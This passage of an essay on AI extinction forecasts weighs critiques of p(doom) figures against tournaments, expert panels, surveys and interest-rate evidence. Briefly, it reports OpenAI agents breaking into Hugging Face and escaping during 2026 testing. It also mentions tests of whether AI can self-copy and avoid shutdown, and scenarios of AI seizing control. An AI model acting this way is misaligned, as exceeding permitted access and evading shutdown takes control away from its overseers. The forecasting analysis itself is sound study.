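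The forecasts that come closest to using a model are mostly about when powerful AI will arrive. Several assume that it will need about as many computations as a human brain, and then make further assumptions about how many that is. Even a correct arrival date wouldn't give the chance of losing control. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) addresses the risk more directly by sorting the ways in which humanity might survive and deriving rough values of p(doom) from them. Like Carlsmith's six claims, this scheme helps people find where they disagree, but the numbers they put into it are still judgements.

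Another difference, noted by a reader commenting under the essay, is that astronomers can state the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, as part of making a product that works. A p(doom) therefore usually contains an unstated guess about future safety work and regulation, which makes it awkward to use when deciding how much of either to demand.

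Forecasters then have only judgement to rely on, and some of those who publish estimates say so. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Hinton telling CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". The same article reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of AI doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

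Narayanan and Kapoor cite a months-long forecasting tournament from 2022, which is better evidence than celebrity guesses. Informed participants' estimates still differed by a factor of a hundred or more. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons participants gave and found hardly any quantitative models. The reasons included that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, that it might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, and that it would look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch any better than a reader's.

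### Could a good track record help?

People trust weather forecasters without checking their calculations because the forecasters have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record doesn't justify the same trust in forecasts of AI existential risk, because skill at predicting other events may not carry over. If someone who was brilliant at predicting elections forecast an alien landing, nobody would start preparing for aliens. They also argue mathematically that scoring rules barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating the probability of rare dangers.

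Suppose forecasters F and G answer two different sets of questions, in each of which the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Both know every true probability, which is an extremely generous assumption. F always reports it. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each would have to answer around a hundred million questions before there was a 95% chance that F had the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion for the Brier score.

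They reason that F and G behave differently only on a fraction e of the questions, where e = 0.01 is G's floor. On those questions, F's expected advantage is of order e in log score and e² in Brier score, so over all questions it shrinks to e² and e³. Luck makes each forecaster's score vary from question to question with a variance of about 0.1, so the average over N questions has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N). For F's advantage to stand out from this noise, N has to be of order 1/e⁴ for the log score and 1/e⁶ for the Brier score, which is 10⁸ and 10¹² questions. They conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

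That conclusion depends on F and G answering different questions. The calculation below is this reference's own, not the essay's. If F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, because they give identical forecasts and get identical scores whenever the true probability is above 1%. F's average advantage in log score is still about e²/4 per question, but the variance of the difference between their scores is now also about e²/4. For 95% confidence, the average advantage must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which gives N ≈ 1.645² × (e²/4) ÷ (e²/4)², or about 11/e². If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, the mean and the variance are both about e/4, and N falls to about 11/e. The same method gives roughly 8/e² and 8/e for the Brier score.

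| Questions that F and G answer | Needed with log score | Needed with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, probabilities from 0 to 1 (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about a trillion |
| Same questions, probabilities from 0 to 1 (own check) | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| Same questions, all below 1% (own check) | about 1,100 | about 800 |

The figure of 1,100 can be explained without formulas. G's forecasts imply that eleven of the 1,100 events will happen, but if the true probabilities are spread evenly below 1%, we should expect only five or six. This calculation is approximate because so few of the events happen. Larger exaggerations can be detected with fewer forecasts. If someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If the forecasts were right, the chance of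 none happening would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰).

So overestimation of tail risks can be detected in principle, but doing so is hard in practice. Few people have answered a thousand unrelated questions about rare events, and distinguishing a risk of one in 10,000 from one in a million would take about 30,000 questions. Even a perfect record on coups and earthquakes would not show that a forecaster's skill extends to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's simple point about the election forecaster and the aliens is therefore a better argument than their mathematical one.

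### Reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high

If nobody can check the forecasts, any bias in them will go uncorrected. Election forecasters who overestimated incumbents' chances would find out after a few elections, but people who overestimate the risk of AI doom may never do so. Narayanan and Kapoor think an upward bias is likely because many people become AI researchers believing that AI can change the world, and such people can reasonably fear that the change will be terrible. They add that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment among AI safety researchers. The forecasting community also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about existential risk.

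Selection can also make the estimates too low. Someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone may well refuse to build it, and people who make their living from AI have a motive to think it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that there are reasons for underestimation, but say they find them less persuasive and leave them out.

They also distrust the scoring rules. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens, so they infer that people who are unsure should report the high end of their range. But as they acknowledge in another footnote, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean. Suppose a forecaster sees a nine-in-ten chance that the risk is one in 10,000 and a one-in-ten chance that it is 10%. The mean is about 1%, a hundred times the figure the forecaster thinks most likely. That is the right number for weighing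 costs against benefits, even though it may look inflated, because if humanity faced a thousand such situations, about ten would end in catastrophe.

Their worry about *reciprocal scoring* is more serious. Nobody can wait until 2100 for results, so organisers sometimes reward forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. This worked as well as ordinary scoring when researchers tried it on the effects of Covid-19 policies. The method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess one another's answers. But the medians from the 2022 tournament are now public, so a forecaster can start from those. Estimates might then converge without any new evidence, and outsiders would take this for a growing consensus. An estimate that was too low could persist for the same reason.

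### What the state must justify

Numbers of this kind can mislead even when everyone involved is honest. Khan, when chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that word for a figure about a thousand times lower. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears, so everyone might as well skip the numbers. They worry more about policymakers who use the numbers in a cost-benefit calculation. With billions of lives at stake, a risk of 1% instead of 0.01% could seem to justify stopping AI development altogether, and those who also count all future generations end up close to Pascal's wager.

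The rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is about political legitimacy. People can ignore published odds for the Kentucky Derby, so whoever publishes them doesn't have to explain them. A government that restricts people has to explain why, and if it acts on a forecast, the forecaster has to provide the explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The government would have to tell the people and companies that benefit from these models that they were making a sacrifice because of a guess.

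Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions, who must justify their probabilities and answer any suspicion that these are too high. Opponents don't have to show that the risk is low. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the biases that might make estimates too low. They would want the same scrutiny of low estimates if people ever used those to demand restrictions.

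It is hard to see why only restrictions need this kind of justification. A government that lets a company train a superintelligence also exposes people to a possible danger, relying on a belief that the system will be safe, which many of them reasonably reject. If the state owes an explanation to people whose lives others may put at risk, as well as to people whose freedom it limits, then it must also justify permitting the training. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that exposing people to a danger wrongs them only if the danger is more than a guess. But then the disagreement is again about how much evidence is enough, which the principle alone does not settle.

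### Not knowing the odds does not make them low

Alexander calls the mistake he sees in arguments like this the *safe uncertainty fallacy*, the inference that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, that existential risk from AI was a distant possibility like every other imaginable future, and that society should "take the plunge".

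Alexander asks what people would do if astronomers spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would conclude that the ship was harmless just because there is no base rate for such an event. Listing a hundred possibilities (the aliens are missionaries, they want to buy uranium, they prefer Venus) and giving each of them 1% would not calm the public either, because a person with enough imagination can always split the harmless possibilities more finely.

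Alexander goes too far when he says that somebody totally uncertain about a claim should give it a 50% chance. A person who knew nothing about AI could just as easily divide the future into "kills everyone", "kills some people" and "kills nobody", and give each a third. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he adds that people who find 50% absurd for AI extinction do so because they know quite a lot, for instance that most technologies have not destroyed the world. This is a better argument, since it means that nobody starts out knowing nothing.

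Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the crude version of the fallacy, since they want governments to act. They favor policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. But they also write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and is "likely to increase x-risk". Another commenter objected that the uncertainty applies to their position too. The claim that restriction makes extinction more likely is itself a claim about the probability of extinction, and it has no reference class or tested model behind it either. The commenter also wondered why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high. Some cheap measures would help in either case. But to decide on an expensive measure that would save humanity if the risk is high and waste a fortune if it is negligible, a government has to judge which is more likely.

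Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, argued that refusing to give numbers only hides such views. When Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk negligible or a policy compatible with a range of estimates, readers can't tell what range they have in mind. She also values seeing how forecasts change over time. In December 2021, Metaculus opened a question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The community's forecast was 34% within days, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, while commentators in well-known outlets were still explaining why Russia wouldn't invade. It invaded on February 24. The example reflects well on forecasting, although the invasion was weeks away and troops were already visible at the border.

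Hickman also imagines two people, one who puts the chance of AI extinction at one in a million and one who puts it at 10%. If an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, the first might move to one in a thousand and the second only to 10.2%, because the first had given such an attack a 1% chance and the second had given it 80%. The first person's numbers are inconsistent, since a 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today, ten times the original estimate. This inconsistency rather helps her case, because nobody could have caught it if both people had just said "unlikely".

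### Probability and confidence

A probability does not show how much evidence supports it. Alexander gives the example of a fair coin and a coin biased in an unknown direction, which both have a 50% chance of landing heads. He thinks anyone who cares about the difference can ask how much evidence there is. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) show in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* why a government ought to ask. They separate the probability of a claim from the analyst's confidence in it, and divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much further study would be likely to change the estimate.

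In standard decision theory, the strength of the evidence behind a probability doesn't directly matter, so a 10% based on guesswork should lead to the same choice as a 10% based on extensive data. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the strength of the evidence does matter for the ethics of doing harm, which is why juries may not convict on hearsay however sure they feel. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a Syrian nuclear reactor was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he could report this only with low confidence because analysts had not found the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to bomb the reactor.

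Four years later President Obama ordered the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound on weaker evidence. The head of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. But by then the analysts had run out of ways to learn more, and every week of delay made it more likely that the people inside would notice or leave. In Syria the reactor was years from producing material for a bomb, and analysts could still learn a lot more.

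Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested these ideas on 223 national security professionals, who judged hypothetical decisions such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. All three aspects of confidence affected their judgements separately from the probability. The experiment shows that officials can use such information, but not that they use it well.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work and say that AI forecasts do badly on the reliability of the evidence and on the range of opinion, which is hard to dispute. They don't apply the remaining test, and it may not favour them. Elsewhere in the essay, they write that hardly any evidence could change anyone's mind about extinction from AI. If so, waiting for better estimates is pointless, and governments are closer to Obama's position than to Bush's. The case for waiting is much better if research can settle the matter soon, and before the danger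 arrives.

### The argument since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor have since moved towards the view that research can settle whether catastrophic misalignment is a real risk. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published their long essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet and repeats their case against the probabilities. It also defines a *speculative risk* as one whose true value may be zero, where further research could show whether it is. Early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. That risk was speculative in this sense because further measurements could resolve the question, and they soon did. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risk of nuclear war is not speculative, because it depends on how the future unfolds and no measurement will remove it. They classify catastrophic misalignment as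 a speculative risk, like YR4.

Under this definition, a risk can be speculative and still deserve attention. Astronomers observed YR4 with telescopes even though the true risk might have been zero. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to fund research on AI risks and collect evidence about failures. They also expect ordinary caution to prevent much of the harm, since a system that misreads its instructions should fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusts it with major ones. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did fail early, but they caused damage while they were still being tested.

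The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejected the distinction in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. The middle half of Metaculus estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Somebody with perfect foreknowledge would give 0% or 100% in both cases. The group accepts that AI is harder to forecast, but considers this a difference of degree. That is fair, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already said in 2024 that reference classes differ by degree, and a tenfold gap is much easier to work with than a gap of a hundredfold or more.

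The AI Futures Project also recalls March 2020, when some people extrapolated the spread of the coronavirus and others didn't worry about a global disaster because the forecast relied on too many unproven assumptions. The sceptics were badly wrong. The group admits that there are opposite examples, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, and says it only wants people to act on their best guess instead of assuming that uncertainty means safety. COVID is a good warning against demanding proof, but it is less useful as a guide to AI because epidemiologists had earlier pandemics to study.

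The 2025 essay argues that the downsides of preventing extinction are hard to measure too, not just its probability. Nobody can reliably measure the benefits that people would lose if governments restricted AI, or quantify the harm of limiting freedom without adequate justification. The essay notes that some scholars opposed California's AI safety bill mainly because they thought the state was exceeding its authority. If this is right, even a perfect p(doom) would not be enough for a cost-benefit calculation, and nobody could use such a calculation to show that restrictions do more harm than good.

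Narayanan and Kapoor's most recent contribution, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), replies to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson had found their account of AI's economic effects persuasive but thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary action by governments. Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary if it responds to harms that people anticipate but have not yet seen, limits the liberty of people not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency powers. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. They consider voluntary testing before a model's release fairly mild and export controls on chips modest. They see licences for models and bans on open models as much more drastic, and would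 rather spend the effort on helping society withstand attacks.

This leaves room for precaution, so it is more flexible than their advice in the 2024 essay, where they told governments to reject restrictions on AI development. But to judge whether a danger justifies a drastic measure, anyone using a sliding scale still needs at least a rough idea of how likely the danger is.

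## The case for forecasting extinction like anything else, and what the forecasts say

Using Narayanan and Kapoor's sliding scale requires at least a rough idea of how likely the danger is, and one group of researchers has spent years trying to provide it. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has collected experts' forecasts since the 1980s and checked how they turned out. Many well-known commentators did badly, but a few people, whom Tetlock calls *superforecasters*, were accurate year after year. Most of their track record is on world events no more than a year or two away. Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger think people should forecast human extinction much as they forecast elections. They would define the event, set a date, ask many people, reward accuracy and use nearer events as tests. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director,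 has been doing this for AI since 2022.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock don't promise to find the true probability of extinction, but they argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that even one to five years of foresight would be very valuable if governments used the time to change course. They expect the most useful participants to be people who revise their beliefs quickly, not visionaries who see decades ahead.

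A forecast needs a clearly defined event, and even professionals sometimes get the definition wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) credits Amodei with a 25% estimate of human extinction, although he was talking about things going "really, really badly". The institute's own questions are stricter, usually defining a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population, about 820 million people today. Below, "AI catastrophe" means an event that meets this definition and is caused by AI.

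### Bets nobody can collect

Bets are the usual test of whether people believe their forecasts, but anyone who wins a bet on extinction will be dead and unable to collect. One way around this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by January 1, 2030. If Yudkowsky discounts future money by 2% a year on top of inflation, he should accept only if he thinks the chance of survival is below about 65%.

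We can learn little about smaller probabilities from bets of this kind. If someone thinks extinction within ten years has a 10% chance, the fair repayment on $100 is $111 plus ordinary interest. The extra $11 comes to about 1% a year, which is less than the difference between what banks charge safe and risky borrowers. An ordinary bank loan would suit that person just as well, since it wouldn't be repaid after extinction either.

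The other problem is the wait for outcomes, because forecasters can't learn without feedback. One workaround is reciprocal scoring, which Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. The organisers randomly assign accurate forecasters to two teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast, so they can score everybody within days. Karger and colleagues argue that the best way to guess what thoughtful strangers will conclude is to think hard about the question yourself. But if both teams agreed to answer 50% to everything, they would get perfect scores and nobody would learn anything. The researchers therefore propose rules against collusion and lazy guessing, and they concede that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

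Another workaround is to ask about an earlier event whose outcome would change people's estimates of extinction risk. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of passing a demanding programming test by 2030. If it passes, the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 is about 13%, and if it fails, about 1%, so the result is useful evidence about the risk. A question about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series wouldn't help, because the probability is about 9% either way.

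They turn this into a measure called the evidence ratio. It is the difference between the average forecast if event A happens and the average forecast if it doesn't, divided by the typical spread of opinion among forecasters in each case:

Evidence ratio = |mean P(X given A) − mean P(X given not A)| ÷ (ε + average standard deviation)

Here X is the catastrophe and ε is a small constant. If the spread in the programming example were four percentage points in each case, the ratio would be about 3. For the Red Sox it would be about zero. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried the approach on the AI debate. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew 75 questions from the interviews.

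A conditional forecast is not a claim about cause and effect, though it is easy to mistake for one. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that if the Democrats win an election because the economy is already bad, a forecast of a bad economy after their victory doesn't show that voting for them does harm. Forecasts about AI policy have the same problem. Governments might ban the training of large models only after a terrifying accident, so forecasters could sensibly give catastrophe a higher probability with a ban than without one, even if they all thought a ban would help. Karger and colleagues try to avoid this by telling forecasters to suppose that a government adopts the policy immediately and nothing else changes, but then nobody can ever check the answer.

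### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. Participants forecast first alone and then in teams, and could win money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that persuaded others. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe by then, the median was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters.

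The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, across all causes, experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% and of a catastrophe at 20%, while superforecasters put them at 1% and 9%. The two groups differed most over AI, but superforecasters still thought it more dangerous than anything else on the list. They gave it a 0.38% chance of causing extinction, compared with 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens.

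Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the organisers hoped that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus. The two groups did not reach one in four months of discussion, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled, in a comment on the announcement, waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question in the meantime.

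The experts were an unusual sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19%. One commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas. Another noted that Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, which had also done very well in recent contests, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, though two groups are a tiny sample.

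A more basic worry is that people's estimates may depend on how the question is worded. In a separate survey, the institute found that the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when it asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording probably mattered less in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a commenter replied that a much smaller effect could still matter. If different wording lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of a thousand, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000.

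Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts also gave lower probabilities of extinction from every cause. This would be a reason to favour the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting opinions also tend to be good at predicting events. But it could also mean that people with common opinions find it easier to guess what others think.

### Why the two sides disagree

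In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts, referred by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Because the participants were chosen for their disagreement, these figures are a poor guide to what experts in general think.

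Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which suggests that misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. They also had similar expectations about technology. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave an 88% chance. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also differed on whether AI systems would often develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain hard even for a very capable AI, and how well society would respond.

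The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being, and the worried group giving 40%. The sceptics spread that probability fairly evenly over the millennium, while the worried group put most of theirs before 2100. Many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. Given their 30% forecast, the 0.12% figure alone is not good evidence that superforecasters think AI is harmless.

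The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow the gap between the sceptics and the worried group. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics said real demonstrations of danger would do more than theory to change their minds, and the worried group would become somewhat less worried if years of progress produced none. On average, the answer to one of the top questions would narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points. The OpenAI agents' escape in 2026 is close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics meant, although a break-in during a test is still some way from showing that people cannot switch an AI off.

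The worried group put more weight on long theoretical arguments than the sceptics did. One commenter suggested that this was because anyone predicting a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who can point out that it has never happened. Another agreed that this was probably why, but still thought the sceptics' refusal to change their minds was strong evidence against the worried side. Long arguments about the future are usually wrong, they argued, so one that fails to persuade clever people with good track records probably isn't good enough. That is a fair point, but it depends on superforecasters being good at forecasting AI.

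### How the first answers turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the outcomes with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, including on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

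| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| The actual MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four events were unrelated, the results would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But the same few advances in language models lie behind all four, so the evidence for the experts is much weaker than that.

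The experts were further off than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable energy cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year; superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in AI, where that made their forecasts more accurate.

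Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably better than a typical individual's and slightly better than predicting no change, but not better than extending the trend.

Superforecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that when they promise something in six months, people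 should expect it in six to eighteen. So a superforecaster's low estimate deserves less deference on AI than on an election.

### The expert panel and the AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. In May and June 2026, the panel's AI experts gave a median probability of an AI catastrophe of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports how those figures change with the speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

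| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, any speed of progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The 5% forecast for 2100 is less than half of what AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, although AI has advanced much faster than most of them expected. The most likely explanation is that the institute asked different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

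LEAP also asks about events that people can check. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. The superforecasters were the most pessimistic group about these smaller disasters, although in 2022 they had been less worried than the experts about extinction. Other forecasts can be checked sooner. Experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

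Even careful definitions can exclude closely related events. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because the question covered only first public releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

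In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which uses AI models as forecasters. The first ensemble consisted of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. On September 10 their median forecast, which AIRO uses as its headline figure, was a 0.01% probability of an AI catastrophe within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. This implies an average risk of almost 0.3% a year after 2030, nearly thirty times the risk in the first year. Harford reports a figure of less than 5% by 2050, but he may have seen a later forecast, since the dashboard runs weekly.

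The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. When the institute asked them to suppose that AI abilities would improve faster over the next six months than they expected, their forecasts for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.67%.

In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's test of forecasting ability, so these forecasts deserve some attention. But Alexander lists two weaknesses. About a year earlier, models did much worse on the institute's conditional questions than on ordinary ones. AI forecasters also underestimate AI progress, just as people do. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of mathematics' most famous open questions, during the year, and AI went on to solve one within that time.

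The four models' forecasts are also not independent of one another, since OpenAI made two of the models and Anthropic made two. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and reads sources before answering. It can easily find forecasts that people have already published, so agreement between models and people is weaker evidence than it seems.

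### Surveys of AI researchers

Other surveys give far higher numbers, often because they measure something else. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarised one result as a one-in-five chance, within five years, of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that could kill millions. The survey's definition of catastrophe makes this hard to compare with LEAP's 0.3% by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a cyberattack that caused $101 billion in losses and killed nobody would qualify.

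In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, put the probability above 10%.

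The answers depended on the question's wording. Researchers asked about AI advances causing such an outcome gave a median of 5%, while those asked about people's inability to control advanced AI causing it gave a median of 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more likely. As with Tversky and Kahneman's detailed stories, naming a more specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to believe.

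The same researchers were just as inconsistent about timing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the survey's median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, but its median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The first date was 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted the year before.

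Non-response is another weakness, because only about 15% of the invited researchers took part. If 45% of those who answered put the risk above 10%, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7% to 92%, depending on the views of those who didn't answer. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey can't rule out a substantial bias in either direction. Selection can have large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked a close variant of one of the questions beforehand, gave an average of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers.

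The respondents are experts on building AI, not necessarily on its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. The respondents' answers are good evidence that fear of extinction is common in the field, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

### What interest rates imply

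Investors have more reason than survey respondents to be careful, because mistakes cost them money. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish use interest rates to work out what investors expect of AI, an argument they first published in January 2023. People have little reason to save if they expect to be dead in ten years, or if they expect AI to make them rich. In either case they would rather spend now, so long-term interest rates have to rise to attract savings.

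In a simple version of the economists' standard formula, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

r = ρ + γg + δ

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly probability of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and g at 2%, the rate is 3%. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years adds about one percentage point. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, the rate would be 11% even with no risk of extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found long-term real rates far too low for investors to be expecting either outcome soon with high probability.

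The bond market is a better test than a private bet on extinction. An investor who thinks the market is wrong can bet that interest rates will rise, and can profit long before the end of the world if other investors come to agree soon enough. But an investor who is right too early may lose money for years, and few funds could wait decades. Many large investors may never have thought about the question.

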